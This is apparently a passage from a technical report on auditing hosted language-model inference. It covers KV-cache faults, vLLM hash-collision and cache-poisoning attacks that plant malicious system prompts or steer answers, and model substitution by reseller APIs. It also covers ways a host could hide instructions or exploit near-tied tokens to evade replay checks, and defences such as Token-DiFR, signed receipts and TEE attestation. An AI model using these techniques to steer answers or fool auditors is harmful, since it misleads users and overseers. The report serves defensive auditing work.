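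The text was the same with and without the injection, and no steering was active during the question, so any difference had to come through the cache. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such an injection, the probability of "yes" rose from about 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. In another version of the test, the researchers could often tell from the model's internal predictions which of nine concepts they had injected.

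Whether this counts as introspection is debatable, but an audit doesn't need to settle that. The probabilities changed even though the vector had been removed. If a host logs the steering vectors active during each request, the correct entry for the second question would be "none". To be useful, the entry must also list the vectors that were active when the server computed each piece of reused state. The same applies to adapters.

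The small effect without the document also matters because one test question can produce nearly identical answers from altered and unaltered state, even when another question would reveal a large difference. Comparing the stored numbers directly avoids having to guess which question would reveal the alteration.

### Hash collisions in vLLM

Even when a cache key includes every relevant setting, a weak hash function can give two different prompts the same key. vLLM had this problem until early 2025 because it computed cache keys with Python's built-in hash function, which isn't designed to resist attack. vLLM uses Python's `None` to represent the missing predecessor of the first block in a sequence. In Python 3.12, the hash of `None` became a predictable constant, so an attacker could work out cache keys in advance.

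Someone who knew a prompt in use could fill the cache with state from a different prompt that had the same cache key, according to *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Later users of the first prompt would then receive answers based partly on the attacker's text. Version 0.7.2 of vLLM fixed the flaw. The open-source vulnerability database OSV, in *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), gives it a low severity score of 2.6 out of 10, which rates the attack as difficult and its damage to integrity as limited.

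That rating may understate the general risk. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) searched for collisions against vLLM's built-in hash for about 30 minutes on two processor cores. The server then reused their planted state every time, which inserted a malicious system prompt and changed later answers. Each attack cost well under a dollar. They also found that vLLM hashed an image's raw pixels but not its dimensions, so two images of different shapes could share a digest. vLLM has since adopted their proposed fixes.

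Collisions remained possible after the fix in version 0.7.2, and vLLM's documentation continued for a time to warn about them and to recommend SHA-256 on servers with several customers. SHA-256 became the default in version 0.11. In a developer's measurement in *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, hashing 50,000 tokens took 3.64 milliseconds with SHA-256 and 0.83 with the built-in function, a difference too small to explain the delay. Operators can still choose a faster, weaker hash, so an auditor should record both the vLLM version and the hash setting.

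### Deliberate changes to stored state

Three further studies show what attackers with different kinds of access can do to cached state. Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, overwrote part of a model's cache with state from another topic. This changed the subject of the answer in 64 of 324 configurations, and only when they overwrote every layer. The attack requires read and write access to the cache in storage or in transit, which an insider at the host might have.

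Ordinary customers can attack a position-independent cache if the service shares it between users. Such a cache reuses a passage's state wherever the passage appears, even though that state also depends on the text that preceded the passage when it was cached. In *HIJACKKV* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues placed crafted text before a common passage and let the service cache the passage's state. When another user's request contained the passage but none of the attacker's text, the reused state steered the answer as the attacker wanted, with an average success rate of 94% on the first attempt.

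In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) changed the table the server uses to track which block of memory belongs to which request, without changing the cached numbers. On a set of medical questions, 5.2% to 41.1% of the altered answers, depending on the model and the judge, recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the question. The attacker has to share hardware with the victim and be able to cause memory faults in it. vLLM's maintainers confirmed the weakness in September 2026 and proposed a patch.

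None of these attacks changes the weights or the victim's prompt, so neither a weight check nor a log of token IDs would reveal them. How much they matter in practice depends on the deployment. An insurer that runs its own model on its own machines and uses only prefix caching has little reason to worry about the second attack, and less reason than a cloud customer to worry about the third.

### Logging, recomputing and runtime checks

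For each request, the server should log how many tokens it reused, which cache they came from and the cache key of each reused block. It should describe the configuration that produced each block: digests of the weights and adapter, the number formats, any active steering, the worker and the time. For a session cache, the log should also list the tokens added since the last rebuild.

In the earlier example, the server processed the insurer's instructions at nine o'clock, received a new adapter at ten and answered the hail question at eleven. A log that recorded only the number of cached tokens would show 640, which would not reveal a problem. A log that also identified the stored state would show that it was computed with the old adapter, although the adapter declared for the request was the new one. That mismatch contradicts the claim about the hail answer, even if the answer is right.

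The operator writes this log, so somebody should also test whether it is accurate. The direct method is to take a sample of requests that hit the cache, compute their state again from the token IDs with caching turned off, and compare. There are a few traps:

- Giving the repeated request a new salt forces vLLM's local cache to recompute, but the connectors that Song and colleagues examined ignore the salt. The operator has to disconnect the shared tier as well.
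- Correct runs also vary slightly, so the operator should measure that variation first and treat only larger differences as suspicious.
- Comparing only the final answers misses faults. Reuse across weight precisions changed wording without reducing accuracy, and three of the models in the rejected-step experiment behaved correctly with the wrong state. The stored keys and values, or at least the token probabilities, give a more sensitive comparison.
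- The state may disappear. vLLM discards the least recently used blocks when it needs room, so the operator has to save the reused numbers for sampled requests at the time. A digest alone is enough only if the recomputation reproduces every bit.

The operator should recompute a random sample of requests, as well as requests handled under conditions that cause trouble, such as in the first hour after an update or on newly started workers.

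Recomputing can show that state was wrong but not how it became wrong. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a server's cache memory for one group of causes while the server runs. Engines such as vLLM reserve one large area of GPU memory, divide it into blocks and keep a table of which blocks each request may use. A bookkeeping mistake can give a request a block that belongs to another request. Ordinary memory checkers don't detect this because the address still lies inside the reserved area.

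In one SGLang bug, the server freed a block that the prefix cache was still using for the opening "It is". Another request then wrote the state for "I see" into the block, and a third request beginning with "It is" read that state. For each block, KVGuard keeps a small record of what may read or write it and which entries contain valid data. It checks this record at five points: when the server assigns or frees a block, builds the block table on the CPU, or copies the table to the GPU, and when the GPU looks up a block or reads or writes its data.

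KVGuard detected all 29 past vLLM and SGLang bugs that Cheong and colleagues reproduced. It also found eight new ones and raised no false alarms. Most of the past bugs produced no visible symptom when replayed, so testing the answers would have missed them. Others did change answers, including a vLLM bug that altered 30 of 64 outputs without an error message.

| Test | Slowdown per output token with KVGuard |
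|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters, vLLM | 3.0% on average |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters, SGLang | 7.4% on average |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, vLLM | 1.8 to 3.7 times slower |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, long prompts, SGLang | Up to 10.8 times slower |

KVGuard's extra memory use was at most 0.11% of the cache. Its developers intend it for testing, investigating incidents and a small share of production machines, and don't recommend running it continuously on every machine. If KVGuard wasn't running on the worker that answered the hail question, a clean result from another machine is evidence about the software but not about that answer.

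KVGuard also doesn't check whether the cache key was right. It explicitly excludes hash collisions, and it wouldn't detect the collision between adapters A and B, because worker B loads the wrong state into a block it is allowed to use. The insurer would need the differential checker for omitted settings, KVGuard for memory errors, and recomputation for whatever both miss.

Customers of a hosted model can do much less. They may see a count of cached tokens, and some services let them turn caching off or set a salt, but they can't see which configuration produced the cached state. Unless the provider supplies a record of that configuration, the cached state used for any answer with a cache hit is marked "unchecked". A cached-token count of zero would help, but it also comes from the provider and may not include every cache in the system.

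## Testing the service from outside and replaying requests

A customer of a hosted model usually can't inspect its weights, adapters or cached state, but can send it questions. The answers may show that the service behaves differently from the model it is supposed to run. An auditor who also has the weights, the exact input and the random seed can rerun a request and check the answer token by token.

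### Comparing answers with a reference

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprints language models by their biases when asked to choose at random, which differ from model to model. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

The test has ten tasks, such as naming a random colour or flipping a coin, in four languages, which makes 40 prompts. Bruckner sent each prompt to 165 models 15 or 30 times at temperature 1, with reasoning turned off and a one-word answer required. The whole survey cost $34.44. For each prompt, the distance between the reference's answers $p$ and the service's answers $q$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

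$$D(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. It is 0 if the two give every answer equally often and 1 if they have no answers in common. The auditor averages it over the prompts and accepts the claimed model if the average is below a threshold.

To measure the error rate, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and compared the halves with each other and with halves from other models. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. With only eight prompts, or about 120 one-word answers, they were 10.6%. This accuracy is impressive for a test that costs a few cents at most, but too low to prove that a particular service substituted a model. If 5 of 100 services had done so, the full test would flag nearly all of them, along with about seven honest ones.

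The test's result also depends on the choice of reference. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.227 between the same model at two providers, and 0.463 between different models. In 10 of 34 comparisons, two providers of nominally the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that updated weights or permitted quantization could explain such gaps. An insurer should therefore take its reference from the developer's own service or from a copy it runs itself.

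The method has several blind spots:

- Bruckner excluded models whose hidden reasoning can't be turned off.
- A provider could recognise the published prompts and send them to the genuine model. Bruckner suggests rewording them, but hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording.
- Bruckner treats prefix caching as harmless, although 13.4% of the requests reported a cache hit. The collision between adapters A and B shows that it isn't always.
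- The test barely registers rare faults. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, only about five of 600 answers will come from it.

An adapter that changes only answers about insurance might also leave the coin flips alone.

### An audit of unofficial APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", resellers that offer proprietary models in places where the developers don't sell them, use their own credentials, and don't document where they send requests. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. They tested eight models on each of three services between September and December 2025.

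The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a database. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.83%) matched the wrong model. On local test servers running known models, LLMmap wrongly reported a substitution in 3% of the tests where there was none and missed 5% of actual substitutions. Those error rates are far too low to explain 11 failures out of 24, although the local test covered only six configurations.

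It is harder to tell what the services were running instead. On two services, "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. But those services scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test, and such a small model is unlikely to do that well. The match was also loose, with distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 between the official service and LLMmap's entry for GPT-5. It is safer to conclude that these services didn't look like GPT-5 and that which model they ran is unknown.

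A service can also pass the identity test and still give much worse answers. All three services passed the test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on the official service to about 37% on each of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning budget cut or turned off. The insurer's claim covers settings as well as the model, so a matching fingerprint would leave much of it untested.

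The researchers also used Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The result depended on the questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three services passed on the AIME problems but failed on two sets of harmful requests. The test also missed 18.67% of the known substitutions. An insurer using this test should include questions about policies and claims, since those are the answers it cares about.

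The audit doesn't show how many of the 187 papers reported results from the wrong model, because it didn't test 14 of the services. The services that passed might also have changed their models soon afterward.

### Why answers alone can't identify the cause

If a test finds a difference, the auditor will want to know whether it comes from the weights, a hidden prompt or something else. The auditor cannot determine this from outputs alone, because Camargo's argument about a single token, discussed earlier, also applies to whole answers.

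Let system A run model $P$ with Camargo's adjustment of $\log(Q/P)$ at every step, and let system B run model $Q$ with no adjustment. As before, $Q$ may use only tokens that $P$ allows. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \prod_t Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \Pr\nolimits_B(y \mid x)$$

Each answer is as likely from A as from B. The same is true of any series of answers, so a test based on them will reach each verdict with the same probability for A as for B, regardless of the number or quality of the questions.

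In practice, a host that wanted to imitate an unrelated model this way would have to run that model to get its probabilities, which would make little sense if the host were trying to save money. Small adjustments, however, take little computation. In the earlier example, a logit rule raised the chance of recommending the roofer Cedar from 20% to 40.5%. A fine-tuned model or a hidden instruction could produce exactly the same percentages.

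The auditor can still detect that something has changed. If the reference model recommends Cedar 20% of the time, 100 independent queries should produce about 20 Cedar recommendations, with a standard deviation of 4. Getting 40 would be very strong evidence that the service differs from the reference.

### Why an exact rerun can fail

Replaying a request means giving a trusted copy of the model the same input and checking whether it gives the same answer. Often it doesn't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one input on Qwen3-235B produced 80 different outputs.

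The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the same request can get different answers mainly because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The number of requests in the batch changes with demand, and the low-level routines may add the numbers in a different order for each batch size. The hail answer can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was. A common explanation is that a GPU's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, but this is mostly wrong, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result every time.

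If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this especially affects reasoning models, where a small difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought. Changing the number or type of GPUs can also change the answer.

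One solution is to use routines that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. An auditor with the same model, software and hardware can then require an exact match. These routines slow the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34.35% for SGLang, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. The operator must also have turned the routines on before the customer asked the question, so they can't help with disputes over earlier answers.

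### Scoring each token with Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, allows for small numerical differences and relies on the auditor knowing the sampling seed. Engines such as vLLM add seeded noise to each logit and choose the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, this selects each token with the probability given by the temperature formula, but the noise is fixed for any one seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce it.

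The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer into a trusted copy of the model. A single pass gives the logits at every position, each based on the tokens the provider actually returned, so one changed token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. The auditor then regenerates the noise $g_i$ from the seed and computes

$$s_i = z_i + \tau g_i, \qquad \delta = \min\!\left(\max_i s_i - s_c,\ \Delta_{\max}\right)$$

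Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $c$ is the token the provider returned. The score $\delta$ measures how far $c$ fell below the top-ranked token. The cap $\Delta_{\max}$ keeps a single extreme token from dominating the average.

Suppose the hail answer begins "Your policy" and the temperature is 1.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Noise from the seed | Total | Score if the provider returned it |
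|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covers | 2.0 | 44% | 0.10 | 2.10 | 1.30 |
| includes | 1.9 | 40% | 1.50 | 3.40 | 0 |
| excludes | 1.0 | 16% | 2.38 | 3.38 | 0.02 |

With this seed, the correct token is "includes". "Covers" is the most likely token overall, but it would be suspicious here because it falls short of "includes" by 1.30. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.15 or less for more than 99.8% of tokens. "Excludes" falls short by only 0.02, which rounding could easily explain.

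Karvonen and colleagues report that typically over 98% of an honest provider's tokens exactly match the verifier's. Their detailed results, rounded below, vary with the model and set-up. The verifier ran vLLM on an H200 GPU.

| Provider's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier's | 99% | 100% |
| Older A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM | 99% | 95% |
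| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 97% | 96% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

For Qwen, the honest Hugging Face set-up matched less often than the 8-bit cache, so the auditor has to decide in advance which differences to allow. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main set of honest examples for this reason.

A few mismatches prove little, so the method averages the scores of many tokens. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a faulty batch of tokens scores worse than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, accuracy at detecting 4-bit weights was 0.9993 with 300 tokens. It was 0.977 when they considered only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, and reached 1 with 1,000 tokens. Detecting the subtler change to an 8-bit cache took up to 10,000 tokens.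 The average score did not reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 unless the verifier used the same hardware as the provider.

Those 300 tokens came from many different answers, so they are evidence about the service as a whole. A single answer provides less evidence. If the insurer's provider secretly used 4-bit weights and 92% of tokens matched, every token in a 30-token answer would still match about 8% of the time, assuming matches are independent.

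The seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, the auditor can still measure how surprising the tokens are on average under the claimed model, but a provider running a 4-bit model can lower its temperature until the average looks right. In the researchers' tests, the simpler method then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

An auditor using Token-DiFR needs the weights, the seed and the provider's exact sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested it with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. The provider of a closed model can replay its own traffic, but an outsider without the weights would need another method, such as a cryptographic proof. Open models are easy to spot-check today at temperature zero, because the seed doesn't matter there, but a dishonest provider could behave well at temperature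 zero and cheat at other temperatures.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Two different models often choose the same token, so a matching token doesn't establish which of them ran, but their activations still differ. In Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, the server multiplies its activations $a$ by a random matrix $M$ with only a few rows and stores the compressed result, $f = Ma$. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, calculates its own version $\hat f$, and measures the distance $\lVert f - \hat f \rVert$.

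This method needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with accuracy above 0.999, and it doesn't require the sampling seed. However, the provider has to modify its software to record the fingerprints. A provider that used a cheaper model would also have to run the correct one to produce valid fingerprints, which would eliminate the savings.

Matching fingerprints show only that the text is consistent with the model, not that the model generated it. Suppose the model's answer mentions a hail exclusion and somebody at the host deletes that sentence. The host can run the declared model over the edited text, record the activations, and pass the check. Token-DiFR would probably flag the edit, because the seeded sampler would have produced the first token of the deleted sentence at that point.

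Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, make the same criticism of internal fingerprints. They study an attacker who controls a server and steals the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. That attacker isn't trying to save money and could run the correct model twice. Rinberg and colleagues recommend replaying the traffic with known seeds on a separate, isolated server, so that the compromised machine doesn't check itself.

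### What a replay shows about hidden context

Replaying the logged prompt also tests the log. Suppose the insurer's log contains its instructions and the hail question, but the host added "Recommend our premium policy where relevant" without logging it. If that sentence changed the answer, some tokens will score badly in the replay. The auditor learns that the logged prompt and the declared configuration don't account for the answer. The cause could be a missing instruction, an adapter, a steering vector or stale cached state.

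Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero in November 2025. Groq and SiliconFlow scored close to the precision they advertised, while Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic diverged more. Manual inspection showed that Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older chat template with an older system prompt. This probably explained much of the difference, but the researchers could not have identified the template from the scores alone.

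The pattern of scores can hint at the cause of a mismatch. With 4-bit weights on Llama, the worst 1% of tokens scored above 1.04. When the researchers simulated a bug that sometimes picked the wrong token from the top two, at least 99% of tokens scored essentially zero, but the worst 0.1% scored above 2.45. Many moderate errors suggest a change that affects every calculation, while a few large ones suggest an occasional fault. A hidden instruction could plausibly produce either pattern.

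A better approach is for the insurer to replay the request with each suspected cause added, such as the previous version of its instructions, an older template or a different adapter. If the scores return to normal with the old template, that template is enough to explain the answer. Another cause might explain it equally well, so the insurer should look for a server record that confirms which template ran.

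A matching replay is stronger evidence about the answer than about the input. The hidden sentence about premium policies might not have affected the answer to a question about hail. The replay would then match even though the claim that the model received no other input was false. That customer would have lost nothing, but the next customer, who asks which policy to buy, could be harmed by the same hidden sentence.

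Like the comparison of token sequences, a replay also misses a backdoor in an approved template if the auditor uses the same template.

A host could also exploit near-ties between words. In the worked example, "excludes" scored only 0.02, so a host that wanted to discourage claims could have chosen it instead of "includes" and blamed rounding. Near-ties are uncommon, and a host that exploited them regularly would raise its average score. But a dispute over one answer may be about a single word, and only an exact replay with deterministic routines would settle it.

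### How many requests to check

Replaying every request would be expensive, so auditors usually take a sample. If a fraction $\rho$ of requests is affected, the chance that $N$ independent random requests include at least one of them is $1-(1-\rho)^N$. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\rho)}$$

The 2025 routing fault that Anthropic described affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. By the formula, the auditor needs 373 requests at 0.8% and 18 at 16%.

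These numbers hold if the auditor draws requests at random from all the traffic in question, the rate of affected requests stays constant during the period, and each draw is independent of the others. They cover only the chance that the sample includes an affected request, and the test may fail to recognise it. If the test recognises 80% of affected requests, the auditor needs 467 requests instead of 373. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unaffected requests would also produce about four false alarms in a sample of 373, compared with about three real cases.

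The assumption that requests are independent is the easiest to violate. Anthropic's routing tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so an auditor who sent hundreds of requests from one account might have tested the same healthy server hundreds of times. The table shows the extreme case, in which all of an account's requests go to one server and the affected share of accounts equals the affected share of requests.

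| Sample | Chance of including an affected request at 0.8% | At 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 373 independent requests | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 18 independent requests | 13% | 96% |
| 380 requests, ten from each of 38 accounts | 26% | 99.9% |
| 373 requests from one account | 0.8% | 16% |

An auditor with access to the provider's logs can avoid this problem by choosing individual requests at random from the whole log. An outsider should use many unrelated accounts, start a new session for each test, and cover every platform through which customers reach the model. Spreading the tests over several days also helps, because a fault may last only a few hours.

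The customer who disputes the hail answer needs a replay of that particular request. This is possible only if the operator kept the input's token IDs, the returned token IDs, the seed, the sampling settings and the identities of the model and adapter. The operator should save the seed even when the customer didn't choose one, because nobody can reliably work it out from the answer.

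## Asking for signed receipts and hardware attestation

Replaying the hail request depends on the provider's own records, which a dishonest provider could fake. A signed receipt prevents the provider from changing its account of a request later. Hardware attestation adds evidence about the code that handled the request.

### What a signed receipt covers

AEX, the receipt format that Guan proposed in March 2026, adds one signed object to an ordinary API response. The object can hold three digests, which Guan calls commitments:

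- The request commitment covers the request as the client sent it.
- The effective request commitment covers the request after any declared rewriting.
- The output commitment covers the complete response.

Before hashing, the software puts the data into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't affect the digest. For a request $R$, the commitment is

$$\mathrm{com}(R) = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\text{label} \,\|\, \mathrm{canon}(B,\, R_B,\, N)\big)$$

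where $B$ is a rule for which fields count, $R_B$ is the content of those fields, $N$ is a nonce (a random number used once) that the client may supply, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data.

Suppose the insurer's application sends the hail question with the customer's name in it. A gateway removes the name, adds an instruction to answer cautiously, and forwards the edited prompt to the model's provider.

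1. The application sends the original request $R_0$ and marks the receipt as required, so a service that can't produce one should return an error.
2. The gateway rewrites the request as $R_1$. It signs a short statement containing $\mathrm{com}(R_0)$, $\mathrm{com}(R_1)$, its own name and a label for the rewriting policy.
3. The provider runs $R_1$ and signs the final receipt, which contains both commitments, the gateway's statement and a digest of the response.
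4. The application recomputes $\mathrm{com}(R_0)$ from its own copy and the digest from the response it received. It compares them with the receipt and checks both signatures.

If the gateway had changed the request without signing a statement, the commitments would not link up and the check would fail.

The application has now detected that the gateway rewrote the request, but it can't recover the new version from a digest. The auditor has to get $R_1$ from the gateway, hash it with the same rule and nonce, and compare the result with $\mathrm{com}(R_1)$. If the gateway had deleted the extra instruction from its stored copy, the two values wouldn't match.

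The client can choose $B$ to cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. If the insurer covered only the messages, a gateway could raise the temperature from 0.2 to 1 without changing either commitment. If the client lists a field but leaves it empty, AEX records that it was absent, so a gateway can't fill it in unnoticed. An auditor should prefer receipts that cover the whole request.

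For an answer that arrives in pieces $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, AEX builds the output commitment as a chain. Without its labels, the chain is

$$h_0 = H\big(\mathrm{com}(R_0)\,\|\,\mathrm{com}(R_1)\big), \qquad h_i = H\big(h_{i-1}\,\|\,H(i\,\|\,y_i)\big)$$

If somebody cuts off a last piece that reads "except on flat roofs", the final value computed from the customer's copy won't match the one in the receipt.

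Guan points out that a receipt doesn't show that a declared rewriting was reasonable. It also doesn't identify the weights or rule out hidden prompts. The host could add "Recommend our premium policy where relevant" after receiving $R_1$, and every signature would still verify. Guan suggests combining receipts with attestation, so that the client first checks what code the host is running.

### How attestation works

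A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a machine whose memory the hardware protects from all other software on it, including the operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine this way. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write an attestation as a signature over a hash of the code and a fresh nonce. With a public key $k$ for the connection added, it becomes

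$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m,\; n,\; k)$$

The insurer would use it as follows.

1. The host starts the protected virtual machine, and the hardware hashes its initial memory. The result is the launch measurement $m$.
2. The insurer's software, acting as verifier, sends a fresh nonce $n$.
3. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself. The hardware signs $m$, $n$ and the public key $k$ with its attestation key $sk$.
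4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and confirms that $n$ is the number it sent. It also compares $m$ with a reference value, which is the measurement that the approved software should produce.
5. The insurer uses $k$ to set up an encrypted connection and sends the hail question through it.

Without the nonce, the host could present an attestation from last month, before it changed the software. Without $k$, it could get a valid attestation from a machine running the expected software and send the question to a different machine.

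Services do these checks in different ways. Phala's product page *Private Inference* describes a client that requests an attestation with a fresh nonce and checks it locally. The client confirms the software version only if the customer has listed which versions to accept. According to OpenGradient's *private inference* documentation, a machine is validated when it joins the company's registry, and clients then get its keys from the registry.

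Mistakes in the connection step can be hard to spot. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes one at Venice, which resells TEE-based inference. The key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted request, and Venice's server rewrote it every time. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this.

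The model also runs mostly on a GPU, which the processor's attestation doesn't automatically cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two solutions. The GPU can have its own protected mode and attestation, as NVIDIA's H100 does, or the system can attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE. The paper leaves connections between accelerators out of scope, although large models usually need several accelerators connected together. An auditor should ask which devices the attestation covers and how they are connected.

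### Data that arrives after launch

The launch measurement covers memory at startup, but a server normally reads its weights from disk later. Two servers that start from the same software image have the same $m$ even if one then loads the approved model and the other a cheaper one. The measurement is evidence about the weights only if the measured code checks or records them.

Tinfoil, which serves models from TEEs, describes its tool Modelwrap in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (2026). Modelwrap splits the packaged model into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, repeating until a single 32-byte root remains. The operator puts the root in the startup command of the operating system's kernel, which is part of the launch measurement. Whenever the serving engine reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the tree of hashes up to the root.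 If the hashes don't match, the engine gets an error instead of the data.

The work per block is small. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, but each step up the tree combines 128 hashes, so the tree has only about four levels. Anyone can download a public model and compute the same root. For a private model, customers can confirm that the root hasn't changed, but they can't tell from it what the model is.

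Modelwrap closes the gap between checking a file and loading it, which Fisa left open in Caleta. But Tinfoil notes that the kernel's check no longer applies once the model is in GPU memory, so it wouldn't detect a server that merged an adapter into the weights an hour later.

Recording is the other option. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes a Linux feature that hashes files as software opens them and writes each hash to a log. It also adds each log entry to a register, which software can extend but can't rewrite:

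$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{entry})$$

The verifier gets a signed copy of the register, recomputes its value from the log, and checks the log for files it doesn't recognise. An adapter loaded from disk would appear there if the logging policy covered that file, but one that arrived over the network and went straight into memory probably wouldn't, because no software opened a file.

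### From the machine to a single answer

A digest of the weights only describes a machine, so to support a claim about the hail answer, the measured code must also sign a statement about that request.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, do this in a system that lets regulators observe an AI agent without seeing its weights. For each model call, code inside the TEE signs

$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(H(w, x, y),\; \text{GPU attestation}\big)$$

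where $w$ is the weights, $x$ is the prompt and context, and $y$ is the output. KNOX creates the signing key inside the TEE and has the hardware certify it. One hardware attestation, which takes about 4 milliseconds, can then support many signatures of about 0.1 milliseconds each.

This comes much closer to a request-level claim than a weight check does, because a different input would give a different digest. But KNOX hashes the weights only once per run, so its statement about a later call depends on the weights having stayed the same. KNOX also works out which system calls each prompt's tools may use, but the hardware attestation covers the launch state and can't show that those limits were installed. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest recording the limits in a runtime register.

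*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) deals with gateways that choose between providers. A study it cites examined 428 such gateways and found that some inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned. In the paper's design, a measured program inside a TEE decrypts the request and follows a contract set by the client. The insurer's contract might say to try provider A first and use provider B only if A times out. Going straight to B would break the contract, even though B is an allowed provider.

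When the answer is complete, the program signs a record of the route, the token usage that the provider reported, the expected charge and a digest of the response. The client checks this record against its own copy of the request and the response. The provider remains outside the TEE, and Wang and Tian state that their result does not establish which model runs behind the name in the API request. If provider A served a cheaper model under the requested name, the record would still pass the client's check.

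The same caution applies to OpenGradient, whose enclave signs hashes of requests and answers for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. Unless the model also runs inside an attested machine, the signature shows only what the enclave relayed, not which model produced the answer.

### A hidden instruction, a wrong adapter and reused state

The papers don't test their designs against a host that adds the sentence about premium policies, applies the budget-policy adapter to a standard customer's request, or reuses attention state that the wrong adapter produced. The results below are therefore inferences from what each design signs and checks.

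| Design | Hidden instruction | Wrong adapter | Reused cache state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | Detected if added between the client and the signer; missed if the signer adds it | Missed | Missed |
| Modelwrap | Detected if it changes a file in the packaged model, such as the chat template; missed if it arrives later | Missed if the adapter comes from outside the package | Missed |
| KNOX | Detected if the hashed input includes it and the auditor knows the expected input | Missed if the adapter stays separate from the base weights | Missed |
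| Attested gateway | The gateway's operator can't add it unnoticed; the provider can | Missed | Missed, though the record includes the provider's count of cached tokens |

The KNOX entry for hidden instructions depends on what the code hashes. If it hashes the messages before the chat template runs, the digest won't cover a sentence the template adds. The auditor should ask whether $x$ means the messages, the rendered text or the final token IDs, which are the best choice.

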